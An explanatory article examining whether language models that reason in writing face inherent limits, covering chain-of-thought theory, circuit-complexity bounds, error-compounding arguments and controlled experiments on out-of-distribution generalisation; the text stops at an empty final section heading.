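# Do language models that reason step by step have inherent limits that humans do not?

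## How language models reason in writing, and what would make a limit inherent

A large language model is a neural network that estimates which word, or piece of a word, comes next in a passage. By doing this repeatedly, it writes answers, computer programs and mathematical proofs. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Since 2024 the leading models have written out long intermediate reasoning before they answer, and their results in mathematics and programming have improved sharply.

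Researchers disagree about how far written reasoning can take language models. Some hold that it still falls short of human thinking in ways that bigger models and longer training will not fix. Others see the kind of gaps that each new generation of models has tended to close. Much of the dispute depends on the meaning of "inherent", which people use in at least four ways. To tell these apart, readers need to know roughly how the models work.

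### How a model produces text

Software splits the text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These numbers go through a stack of layers, each of which brings in information from earlier tokens and transforms the result. After the last layer, the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass and yields one new token. The program picks this token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

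What the layers compute depends on the network's weights, billions of adjustable numbers that training sets. The developer feeds the network an enormous amount of text and, at each position, adjusts the weights so that the token that actually came next becomes a little more probable. A model with only this training is called a base model. Developers usually train it further, for instance to follow instructions, and then freeze the weights, which are normally the same for every user and conversation.

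When a language model answers, it can use only what is in its weights or its context window, the text it can read at once. It can learn a task from examples in that window (in-context learning), but this doesn't change the weights, so the model loses what it learned once the examples leave the window. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, call the models "memory-less functions" because answering a prompt changes nothing inside them. A chatbot appears to remember the previous message because the software around it feeds the conversation back in at every turn.

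### What writing out the steps changes

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) asked a language model how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the example problem in the prompt gave only the answer, the model incorrectly answered 27 without writing any steps. When the example included the steps, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, then answered 9. These written intermediate steps are called a chain of thought.

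To answer at once, the network has to do both the subtraction and the addition in a single forward pass. The number of layers limits how many operations can follow one another in that pass, a quantity known as serial depth. Once the model has written "3", the next pass takes that 3 as input and can use every layer for the addition. With L layers and T written tokens, a computation can run through roughly L × T layers in sequence instead of L. Two small sums should fit into dozens of layers, so this limit hardly explains the answer of 27; that model had not learned to chain the sums reliably within one pass. The limit does matter on a problem with thousands of dependent steps. The next section covers theorems about how much computing power writing out the steps adds.

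Extra passes alone did not help. When Wei and colleagues had models write a row of dots instead of reasoning, with as many dots as the needed equation had characters, accuracy stayed about the same as without any reasoning. Putting the reasoning after the answer did not help either, so the benefit depended on what the model wrote and on writing it before the answer. The benefit appeared only in models of around 100 billion weights; smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than without them. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, van Duijn and colleagues give the improvement of that period as 16% to 47%.

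In 2022 people had to coax these chains out of a model with examples. Developers now train for them, mostly by reinforcement learning on checkable answers: the model attempts a problem, a program checks the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, described one version in detail. Starting from a base model, it drew 16 attempts at each question and rewarded a correct final answer and a prescribed format, with no reward for the quality of the reasoning in between. Each attempt then received a score relative to its group,

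A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards),

where r is the attempt's own reward. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and leave the format reward aside. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, and training shifts the weights towards the former and away from the latter. If all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and the question teaches the model nothing about getting it right.

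On AIME 2024, a demanding mathematics competition for school students, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. The chains grew longer although the training did not reward length, and accuracy jumped when the developers doubled the maximum length late in the run. Hagendorff (2025) describes such training as teaching a model to spread small steps over many tokens instead of making large inferential leaps inside the network. Models with this further training are called reasoning models, and the dispute is mainly about them.

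### Three things the models are said to lack

The claim about out-of-distribution generalisation is that people cope with situations unlike those they have learned from, while models do well only close to their training data. The claim about continual learning is that people, unlike models, get lastingly better at a job by doing it. The claim about conceptual innovation is that people form useful new concepts, while models solve problems only with concepts they already have.

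Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". In Science News' *Why large language models aren't headed toward humanlike understanding*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed to people's ability to carry concepts into new situations by analogy and metaphor. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as the ability of a system "to keep improving throughout its existence", and adds that most current systems keep nothing from one conversation to the next. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the podcast, considers this the main obstacle to using models as employees. He wrote in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) that a model can learn his taste halfway through a session but loses all of it when the session ends.

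### Four meanings of "inherent"

In the strongest sense, a limit is inherent if the architecture makes the ability impossible, so that no setting of the weights would produce it. This is a mathematical claim, so it needs a proof, and one working example would refute it. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, a 2024 essay, cites theoretical work showing that networks of this type can in principle reason generally, provided they write and reread their own output. The essay also notes that the theory leaves open whether training ever finds such weights.

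In a weaker sense, a limit is inherent if the training method cannot produce the ability. Suitable weights exist, but predicting text and rewarding checkable answers never lead to them. The question on which all 16 attempts fail shows on a small scale how this could happen. Such a limit applies only to a particular training method, and methods change. The standard method in 2022 did not include reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

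People often call a limit inherent only because today's models lack the ability, but a failed test shows only what models could not do at the time. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* picked out the failures that seemed most telling, in rearranging blocks, scheduling meetings and solving the visual puzzles of a test called ARC. Reviewing the essay 18 months later, its author wrote that essentially all of this evidence had ceased to hold for the leading models within four months. A failure may still be a symptom of a deeper limit, but showing that takes a separate argument.

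Finally, an ability may be possible but require more data, computation or practice than anyone can supply. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, interprets the continual-learning gap this way. In a reply to Patel's Dwarkesh Podcast essay, he argued that people, too, learn on the job largely by noticing what went well and adjusting. Models, he said, are worse at judging their own work reliably and have lower sample efficiency, meaning they learn less from each piece of practice. He regards both as differences of degree that are shrinking. A difference of degree can still be large enough to stop a project, but unlike an impossibility, it changes with prices and methods.

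Progress on benchmarks does not by itself show whether a limit is inherent. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Nicholas Carlini compares the usual critique of language models to the objection that building taller towers will never get anyone to the moon, even though each one gets closer. Someone who measured only the height of the towers would see steady improvement.

### Which system, and which humans

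The answer also depends on which system one is judging. A base model may fail a test because it does not answer in the required format, even when the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers show that it has the ability. A reasoning model can work at length, but only within its context window. An agent is a model inside software that lets it run programs, search and keep notes. A still larger system is a company's whole development cycle, in which developers collect what the models did and train the next version on it.

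A model can lack an ability at one of these levels and have it at another. Van Duijn and colleagues describe models that write a correct algorithm for a problem but make mistakes when they carry out the steps themselves. The difficulty goes away when the model has an interpreter to run the program. They add that people who can explain long division also make mistakes when they divide 12345 by 42. They also cite the philosophical view that a notebook someone reliably consults is part of that person's thinking. Anyone who accepts that view for humans has little reason to test models without similar aids.

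Whether a language model can keep learning depends almost entirely on the level considered. A frozen model retains nothing. An agent that keeps a file of notes retains something, although Patel doubts that notes can convey a skill. He compares the method to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written instructions. A company that retrains on its models' work produces systems that have learned from experience, but with a delay. An *AI 2027* co-author, also replying to Patel, described how that delay might shrink if companies retrained every week and eventually every day. Daily retraining would be hard to distinguish from learning on the job.

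The human standard of comparison also needs to be chosen carefully. Patel compares models with an ordinary capable employee, such as a video editor who after six months knows what the channel's audience likes. Claims about conceptual innovation tend to compare them with the best scientists, or with what a scientific community achieved over decades with journals, instruments and thousands of members. Most people never introduce a scientific concept, and a large team of agents, retrained at intervals, would be a fairer match for a community than a single model in a single conversation. Individual humans are not fully general either. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* gives the example of seven-dimensional noughts and crosses, which has simple rules but which hardly anyone could play in their head. A task that feels like a basic test of generality is often just one that falls within human experience.

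### The argument in four premises

Most versions of the sceptical case fit one pattern. Here, C stands for the ability in question, and AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive work, though definitions of AGI vary.

1. Humans have C.
2. These models lack C.
3. More scale and more training will not supply C.
4. AGI needs C.

If all four hold, scaling and training these models further will not produce AGI. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel gives the continual-learning version of this argument, that either the models will soon learn on the job in a self-directed way or AGI is not imminent. Scott Alexander argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that AGI could still arrive soon even if it does not come from these models.

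How strongly a limit supports premise 3 depends on the sense in which it is inherent. If the architecture made a task impossible, that would establish the premise for any amount of training. A limit of the training method supports it only until someone changes the method, and a cost limit supports it only at current prices. A test that today's models fail establishes only premise 2.

The three claims can also fail at different premises. The claim about generalisation can fail at premise 2, if newer models pass the tests that older ones failed, or at premise 1, if the tests demand a generality that people also lack. In the case of continual learning, premise 2 is close to true by definition for a model with frozen weights, so the dispute is about whether notes, longer context windows and retraining can fill the gap. Premise 4 is also in dispute. Greenblatt expects AI to automate AI research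 fully before it matches the best human sample efficiency at learning on the job. If he is right, much of what people want from AGI does not depend on closing that gap.

When C is conceptual innovation, the argument has a problem if the meaning of C changes between premises. If C is what Darwin did, premise 1 is true of very few humans, and an AI could match nearly everyone at nearly all cognitive work without it. If C is the modest inventiveness of an ordinary person who finds a new way to solve a problem at work, premises 1 and 4 seem true, but premise 2 needs evidence that models lack this inventiveness too. Their failure to produce a new theory of evolution would not be evidence of that.

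## What written reasoning lets a model compute

Theorists have proved that models that answer at once have limits whatever their weights are, although the most striking proofs rest on an unproved conjecture. The same line of work suggests that models can compute more when they write out their steps first.

### One forward pass as a shallow circuit

Almost all large language models are transformers. Their layers use attention, which gathers information from earlier positions in the text by taking a weighted average. Theorists study what transformers can compute by comparing them with circuits of logic gates that turn input bits into an output bit. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from input to output, and corresponds to serial depth in a network.

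TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve using NOT, AND, OR and MAJORITY gates. Constant depth means that one fixed depth, say 12, is enough for inputs of every length n, while the number of gates may grow with n, but no faster than some fixed power of it. A MAJORITY gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1, and every gate except NOT may take any number of inputs. TC0 includes multiplying and dividing long numbers. Without MAJORITY gates it shrinks to AC0, whose circuits cannot compute whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s.

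A transformer that answers without first writing out its reasoning can compute only what TC0 circuits can, because its number of layers does not grow with the length of the text. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) outlines the usual proof, which replaces each operation in a layer with a small circuit and then joins the circuits together. Averaging over n positions is the step that requires MAJORITY gates. Each layer has constant depth and the number of layers is constant, so the whole circuit has constant depth, whatever the weights are.

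The proof assumes that the number of bits the network uses to store each value is proportional to log n, which is enough to record a position in the text. Unlimited precision would make the network more powerful, but no computer has it. Real models use a fixed 16 or 32 bits. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved a tighter limit, AC0, for fixed precision.

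### Five cups

Five cups, A, B, C, D and E, stand in a row with a ball under cup A. Each move swaps two cups, and the task is to say where the ball is after n swaps. For example, swapping positions 1 and 2 gives BACDE. Swapping 2 and 5 then gives BECDA, 3 and 5 gives BEADC, and 1 and 4 gives DEABC, so the ball is now in position 3.

Tracking five cups through a series of swaps is easy for a model that writes down the arrangement after each swap. Five cups have 120 possible arrangements and ten possible swaps, so a table with 1,200 entries gives the result of every possible step. The model only has to look up the entry for the last arrangement and the next swap. People who watch a street cup game also update one arrangement at a time.

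Tracking the cups without intermediate steps is believed to be impossible at fixed depth once n is large enough. A theorem that David Barrington proved in 1986 implies that tracking five cups is as hard as any problem in NC1, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with depth proportional to log n. If constant-depth circuits could track five cups, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class, which most complexity theorists consider very unlikely. Li and colleagues allow any rearrangement at each step, but this is no harder than allowing only swaps, because four swaps can produce any rearrangement of five cups. With four cups or fewer, the rearrangements have a simpler structure that lets a constant-depth circuit track them.

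As of August 2026, when the entry *TC0 wires* in an online list of open problems was last checked, no one had proved that TC0 and NC1 differ. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that it is still open even whether TC0 equals P, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomially many steps. This may not stay open for long. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) describes AI systems that, within a few days in November, proved lower bounds he had thought nearly as hard to prove as P ≠ NP. Some limits on transformers don't depend on unproved conjectures. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) credits Chen and colleagues with the first such limits for multi-layer models of the kind that generate text. These limits depend on how much information each layer can move, measured as the number of attention heads times their width times the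 bits of precision.

The theorem concerns what happens as n grows without limit, so it does not determine the n at which a particular model will fail. A network can also combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes ten rounds for 1,000 swaps and twenty for a million, which might fit in a model with dozens of layers. A chatbot that loses track of a cup after 15 swaps has therefore failed to learn a method that its layers could probably carry out, and Barrington's theorem does not explain the failure.

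Li and colleagues tested the prediction by training small transformers from scratch. Networks that had to answer directly mostly stayed near 20% accuracy, the rate expected from guessing among five options, while networks that wrote out the running arrangement learned the task. The written steps also gave those networks more to learn from. To test whether that explained the improvement, the researchers trained other networks with the running arrangements as extra targets but did not let them read their own output back. These still did badly, so the improvement depended on feeding each result into the next step. The same theory explains why a row of dots did not help in Wei and colleagues' experiment, since a dot carries no intermediate result.

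### How much the steps add

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) analyzed how much more a transformer can compute as its chain of thought grows relative to the input. The table combines their results with Li and colleagues' tighter bound for short chains.

| Tokens written before the answer (input length n) | What a transformer can compute |
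|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About n | Everything a finite-state machine can, including the five cups |
| Polynomially many | Exactly the problems in P |

A very short chain adds nothing, because there are only n possible chains of log₂ n binary tokens and a parallel circuit can try them all at once. For long chains, Merrill and Sabharwal show how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a long tape. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved in one step, so the chain serves as the machine's memory. To find the symbol under the machine's head, the network adds up all the past moves to get the current position, finds the last time the head was there and reads what the machine wrote.

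The same contrast appears in school mathematics. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations, both modulo a prime. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer of fixed depth and polynomial width can solve these problems at every length without writing out intermediate steps. A transformer with five layers and five attention heads per layer can write out a correct solution to an arithmetic expression of any length, in the notation a pupil would use.

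The proofs behind these results idealise the network. Merrill and Sabharwal use a form of attention that averages equally over a chosen set of positions, whereas real models use a smoother weighting (softmax). They also change how the network rescales its numbers. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that Jiang and colleagues removed the idealised attention in a 2026 proof that a softmax transformer with log-sized numbers and no cap on its steps can simulate any Turing machine.

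Other recent work suggests that the computational power comes mainly from the loop of writing and rereading. According to *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026), even a single artificial neuron that reads its own output can compute everything in P, given polynomially many steps and a suitable neuron for each input length. Being able to compute everything in P is therefore hardly evidence of intelligence. Models can also loop without writing words. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes transformers that gain serial depth by running the same layers repeatedly before they write anything.

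The number of steps can still be a serious constraint. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) summarises proofs about a simplified transformer whose attention picks out one position at a time. To find the median of a list, multiply, or check whether a string has an odd number of 1s, this transformer needs a chain of reasoning at least proportional in length to the input. Merrill and Sabharwal's method for deciding whether one point in a network of one-way links can be reached from another takes about n² steps for an input of n tokens, so an input of roughly 500 tokens would fill a context window of 256,000. The theorems assume a window that grows with the problem, but a real model's window is fixed unless its software stores and retrieves notes, and people have a similar problem when they work without paper.

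The architecture of a model that reasons in writing therefore does not rule out any task with a known efficient procedure. The theorems do not settle whether such a model can learn a whole new subject within its context window. That dispute is about serial depth and belongs with the topic of continual learning.

### Why a possible ability may not be a learned one

In these proofs, the theorist chooses the weights by hand, whereas a real model's weights come from training. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that if no weights can solve a problem, no amount of training will help, but the existence of good weights does not mean that a model can learn to use its steps well.

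Feng and colleagues trained models on arithmetic, equations and two standard programming problems. Models that did not write out steps mostly scored below 60%. Models trained on enough worked solutions learned the procedures and could handle inputs longer than those in training. However, the training solutions showed every intermediate step correctly. Developers can generate unlimited solutions like these for arithmetic, but not for problems that nobody has solved. Reinforcement learning does not need worked solutions, but at least some of the model's attempts must succeed.

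A model may also learn a procedure but carry it out unreliably. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* describes an early experiment in which writing out the steps raised accuracy at evaluating polynomials from 8.8% to only 20.1%, although the task is well within what the theorems allow. Later work found that much of the benefit of a chain of thought comes from carrying out symbolic steps, which a conventional program does even better. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) tries to use the theoretical bounds to set a practical depth of reasoning beyond which a model should hand the work to a tool, such as a few lines of code for the five cups.

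### Do errors have to pile up?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has argued that long outputs are bound to go wrong. His slides, quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, define e as the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct ones. If errors are independent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

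P = (1 − e)ⁿ.

If each step has a 1% chance of error, a chain of 100 steps is free of errors about 37% of the time, and a chain of 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 tries. The chance of success halves about every 69 steps.

The algebra is right, but *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) identifies three assumptions behind it: that e is the same at every step, that errors are independent, and that a model never recovers from an error. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) recounts that LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

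Even if all three assumptions held, the formula would not impose a fixed ceiling. Cutting e from 1% to 0.1% raises accuracy on a single step by less than one percentage point, but it lengthens the 50% point from 69 steps to 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) makes the point that, at high accuracy, an improvement that looks negligible on short questions can multiply the length of task a model completes.

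The chance of finishing a long run without error depends heavily on whether errors are independent. Suppose the average error rate is 1% per step, but all the errors fall in a tenth of the runs, which go wrong 10% of the time at each step. About 90% of 100-step runs then finish without any error, compared with 37% if errors are independent. Real runs seem to lie between these cases. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". Its evidence suggests that long runs tend either to go well or to fail badly, for reasons researchers cannot yet predict. This undermines LeCun's formula but offers little reassurance to anyone relying on a particular run.

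The assumption that errors are permanent is the weakest of the three. A wrong sum in a chain of thought does not make a correct answer impossible, because the model can notice it and write a correction. Miranda suggests modelling this with two states, on track and off track. If a run slips with probability e at each step and recovers with probability r, the share of runs on track settles at

r / (e + r).

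If the error rate e is 1% and the repair rate r is 20%, the chance that the reasoning is correct at a given step settles at about 95%, however long the run. With r at zero, the formula reduces to LeCun's, in which that chance decays exponentially. Miranda proposes fitting both formulas to real data but reports no results. If some errors are never repaired, exponential decay returns at a lower rate. For a model that catches 99 errors in 100, the chance of being correct would fall to 50% after about 6,900 steps instead of 69. Without repair, LeCun's argument would apply to people too, since a mathematician who made one uncorrected mistake per hundred steps could not write a long proof either.

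### How reliably models carry out long tasks

LeCun's argument fits best when a model works alone and nothing checks its steps. *LEAD* (2026) tested models on long puzzles without tools, a type of test best known from the Tower of Hanoi (covered in a later section). The overall plan was often trivial or given in advance, and the models failed because small execution errors accumulated. Larger models made fewer errors per step, but the errors still compounded. Breaking the task into parts and checking each move by looking a few steps ahead helped, which is a way of raising r.

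In formal mathematics, checking can make very long arguments reliable. In November 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the exact exponent of matrix multiplication, a number that describes how fast computers can multiply large tables of numbers, with a version for the proof checker Lean. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) rebuilt the Lean version's 592 modules, and two separate checking programs accepted them. If each module had a 1% chance of error and no errors were corrected, all 592 would be right about once in 380 attempts. The system could have made mistakes while writing them, since Lean rejects a faulty step and the author can then rewrite it.

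Most work has no such checker, and some actions cannot be undone. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) follows an agent through 98 actions over 22 minutes. The two that mattered were the only ones that changed anything outside the agent's own session: it renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. LeCun's assumption of no recovery is nearly true for the message. Repeated failures can also turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, so a long run may result from errors as much as it causes them.

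A broader measure is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that this length has doubled about every seven months since 2019. The evaluator METR now puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) reports that public models reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, mostly in software. These results are hard to reconcile with a fixed error rate that training cannot reduce. But a 50% success rate is too low for many jobs. If failures came at a constant rate per hour of task, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete 90% of four-hour tasks, and would reach 99% only on tasks shorter than 25 minutes.

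## What counts as out of distribution, and what controlled training experiments show

With suitable weights, a model could carry out almost any known efficient procedure by writing out the steps. Researchers test whether training produces such weights by giving models problems that differ from the training data, where a model that only imitates familiar solutions should fail. The results depend heavily on how the problems differ and on how varied the training was.

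### Training and test distributions

A training distribution gives the probability of each example that might appear in training, and a test distribution does the same for the test. A test is out of distribution if the two differ, as when a model trains on sums of two four-digit numbers and is tested on sums of two six-digit numbers. A problem can be new to a model and still be in distribution. If the model trains on a million random sums of two four-digit numbers, nearly all the sums in a second random draw will be new to it, but they come from the same distribution.

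A common measure of the difference is total variation distance, which adds up the gaps between the two probabilities of each example x and halves the total:

TV = ½ Σ |P_train(x) − P_test(x)|.

Suppose half the training problems take two steps and half take three, while in the test 80% take two steps and 20% take three. If the two sets are otherwise distributed the same way, the distance between them is 0.3. The distance reaches its maximum of 1 when the distributions have no examples in common. It is therefore 1 whether the test problems are one step longer than any in training or come from a different subject, so a single number like this can't show what kind of novelty a model faces.

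### A new board game

Suppose someone learns a board game at a friend's house. It could differ from the games they know in several ways:

- **Longer problems:** it is a familiar game on a bigger board.
- **New combinations of known steps:** it joins the bidding of one familiar game to the tile-laying of another.
- **A new surface format:** only the pieces and the wording of the rules have changed.
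- **New rules:** it has a kind of move the player has never met.
- **A wholly new subject:** the player has never come across turns, pieces or winning.

Most new games are out of distribution compared with the particular games this player knows, but ordinary compared with board games in general. The same ambiguity applies to a language model that has read thousands of rulebooks but not the new game's. If the model plays well, one observer can call that generalisation and another can say that the game was never really new.

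The player also gets to read the rules, ask questions and perhaps play a practice round. A fair test of a model on a new rule also has to include an explanation of the rule.

### The "mirage" experiments

The training data of large commercial models are secret, so nobody outside the companies can say exactly what is new to a model. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this problem by training models of 62,000 to 3 billion weights from scratch on artificial puzzles, which use two operations on strings of letters. F1 replaces each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter to the end. Given APPL and the instruction F1 F2, the model should write NCCY as its intermediate step and CCYN as its answer.

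Each model trained on one to three of the four possible pairs of operations and was always right on those pairs. One model trained on F1 F2, F2 F1 and F2 F2, and was then tested on F1 F1. It got the intermediate step right every time but the answer right only 0.01% of the time, although its training had included F1 as both a first and a second step. Another model trained only on F1 F2 and was tested on F2 F1. It got every intermediate step wrong because it applied the operations in the order it had learned, but it got every answer right because the order of these two operations doesn't affect the result.

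These failures show that a model can perform each step in familiar settings without learning a rule that it can apply elsewhere. Some of the other failures show much less. Models trained only on F1 F1 scored zero when the question included F2, but neither the training nor the question had explained what F2 does, so a person with the same information could not have answered either.

The tests of length have a similar weakness. Models trained only on four-letter strings got no string of two, three, five or six letters right. One wrote TYYV instead of TYYDV when asked to transform IGLLQ. But when every training example has four letters, the rules "transform every letter" and "write four letters" fit the data equally well. Models did better on new lengths when the researchers packed the training text to contain a range of lengths. To test format, the researchers inserted, deleted or replaced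 tokens in the question, and accuracy fell as they changed more of them.

The models quickly learned a previously unseen combination when examples of it were added that made up about 0.015% of the data, or roughly 70 out of 456,976 if the strings had four letters. Zhao and colleagues regard this as a patch that slightly widens what counts as familiar. It could equally mean that the models already had most of what they needed to handle the combination.

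The study also gives a theorem. Loss is the penalty that training tries to reduce, and B is the largest loss possible on one problem. With high probability,

test loss ≤ training loss + 2B × TV + a term that shrinks with more data.

When training and test share no problems, TV is 1 and the right-hand side is at least 2B. No model can have a loss above B, so the theorem holds however well or badly a model performs. The evidence for the mirage therefore comes from the experiments.

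### When known steps are enough

*Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, 2026) proves a more informative bound by looking at single steps instead of whole problems. The model has seen examples of every step but never a complete solution to the target task. The task takes T steps. At each step, the model reads the current state, which is the text the next step depends on, and writes k tokens.

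1. Until the model makes a mistake, its text is identical to the correct solution. When it makes its first mistake, it is therefore still working from a correct state, like those in training.
2. If no step goes wrong, the answer is right. The chance that some step goes wrong is at most the sum, over all steps, of the chance of a mistake from a correct state.
3. The model always writes the token it considers most probable. If that token is wrong, the right one had a probability of at most ½, so the loss on it, −log p, was at least log 2. Averaged over the k tokens of the step, the loss was at least (log 2)/k. The chance of a mistake at step i is therefore at most k/log 2 times Rᵢ, the average loss at that step.
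4. A wrong answer costs at most B. Putting these together gives

loss on the whole task ≤ (Bk / log 2) × (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T).

If a model gets each of nine steps wrong 0.5% of the time, it fails at the whole task at most 4.5% of the time, even if it has never seen those nine steps together. Like LeCun's formula, this argument counts a chain as failed at the first mistake, but it holds even if errors are not independent. The theorem also bounds the error that comes from learning from limited data. Because one network learns all the steps from pooled examples, this part of the bound grows as √(T/n), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of examples per step, so quadrupling the number of steps only doubles it.

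The experiments used Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model with 4 billion weights, and five operations on strings of Greek letters, such as reversing a string or doubling each symbol. After fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) on 5,000 single steps, the model solved 92% of three-step problems but 22% of nine-step ones. Fine-tuning instead on 1,666 three-step problems, which contain about the same total number of steps, raised those figures to 99% and 79%. When the researchers trained the model on the same three-step problems without the intermediate steps, it solved 5% of nine-step problems.

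The drop from 92% to 22% is too steep for a constant error rate, which would leave 77% at nine steps. A likely reason is that a list of nine pending operations was unfamiliar to a model that had only seen lists of one. The theorem accounts for such a mismatch by adding a term for each step. This term, which is not guaranteed to be small, is the largest difference in loss between training states and target states for any model under consideration.

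One of the two assumptions that limit what the bound explains is that the written state contains everything the next step needs. In the experiments, each line restated the current string and the operations still to do. When Liang and colleagues removed this record, average accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85% to 68%.

The bound also assumes that the model has already trained on the steps. It therefore covers longer problems and new combinations of those steps, but not new rules or wholly new subjects. Each question in the experiments also listed the operations in order, whereas in most hard problems much of the work is deciding which step to take. But a model can also practise choosing steps. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) describes software that splits a long task into calls that each resemble the model's training. Models learned to do the splitting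 on easier tasks and could then do it on longer ones with the same structure.

### Why similar experiments disagree

The two studies used similar puzzles and got nearly opposite results. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, trace such disagreements to how researchers divide problems between training and test. Some combinations that look new are equivalent to ones in training. For example, sorting a string, keeping its vowels and taking the most common letter can give the same result as doing these steps in another order. Small models trained only on final answers seemed to handle new combinations, but their accuracy fell almost to zero once the researchers removed these equivalents. The perfect answers on F2 F1 in the mirage study fit this explanation, and so does the failure on F1 F1, which has a different overall effect from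 every pair in training.

Their second factor is whether the training data includes each operation in enough positions and next to enough different operations. For example, a model that has only seen sorting as the first step may learn that sorting always comes first. Too little variety also hurt models that wrote out their steps.

Better-chosen training data can help a model generalize beyond its training examples. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) changed the training distribution of a small model that answers without written steps. After a long delay, the model combined pairs of facts perfectly, including facts it had never seen combined with any other. In *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training* (2026), 100 two-step examples with few shortcuts raised success on new two-step problems from at most 2.2% to between 17% and 25%, in models of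 4 to 32 billion weights. The gain is modest, because at least one correct solution in 64 attempts counted as success. A model in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) trained on problems of at most four steps and then solved longer ones.

*On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) argues instead that more varied data only widen the range over which a model happens to agree with the rule. It cites the language model T5, which learned to parse nested phrases only to the depth that its extra training examples reached. On this view, no finite benchmark can show that a model has learned a rule, but the same is true of any finite exam given to a person. The argument also assumes that the model computes only what TC0 circuits can, which is true of a single forward pass but not of long written reasoning.

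### Finding a path on a grid map

Neuhaus, Tanchotikul and colleagues (2026), in *In- and Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Reasoning in Multimodal LLMs*, tested whether the form of the written reasoning matters. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a pretrained model that handles images and text, to guide a player across a square map to a treasure without stepping into a lake. Because the model was already pretrained, they controlled only the last part of its training. They used 1,000 maps between 3×3 and 6×6, so the start and treasure were never more than five squares apart in either direction.

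The table gives the share of maps solved when the model received the map as a list of coordinates. The maps were the same in every row, and only the reasoning the model learned to write differed. A* is a standard path-finding procedure that keeps a list of squares still to explore.

| Reasoning in the training examples | 3×3 to 6×6 | 7×7 to 10×10 | 7×7 to 10×10, treasure further away than in training |
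|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 60% | 7% |
| Description of each move in words | 91% | 59% | 9% |
| Coordinates after each move | 93% | 88% | 75% |
| Words and coordinates | 95% | 92% | 83% |
| Steps of A* | 98% | 89% | 74% |

The methods gave similar results on maps of familiar sizes. On larger maps with distant treasures, the models that restated the position after every move did far better than those that only described their moves, which fits Liang and colleagues' result about keeping track of the state. Showing the model every shortest route on the same 1,000 maps, instead of one route per map, raised the 83% to 91%.

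Winding routes were much harder. On maps where the shortest route needed moves in all four directions, the model trained on A* solved 52% of those of familiar sizes and 17% of larger ones. When the shortest route needed eight turns, the model solved 1% of the larger maps. A* works on any map, so the model had not learned to carry it out reliably. Adding 1,000 maps that required all four directions to the training data raised the 17% to 55%. Neuhaus and colleagues would have missed this weakness if they had varied only size and distance.

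### From small models to frontier models

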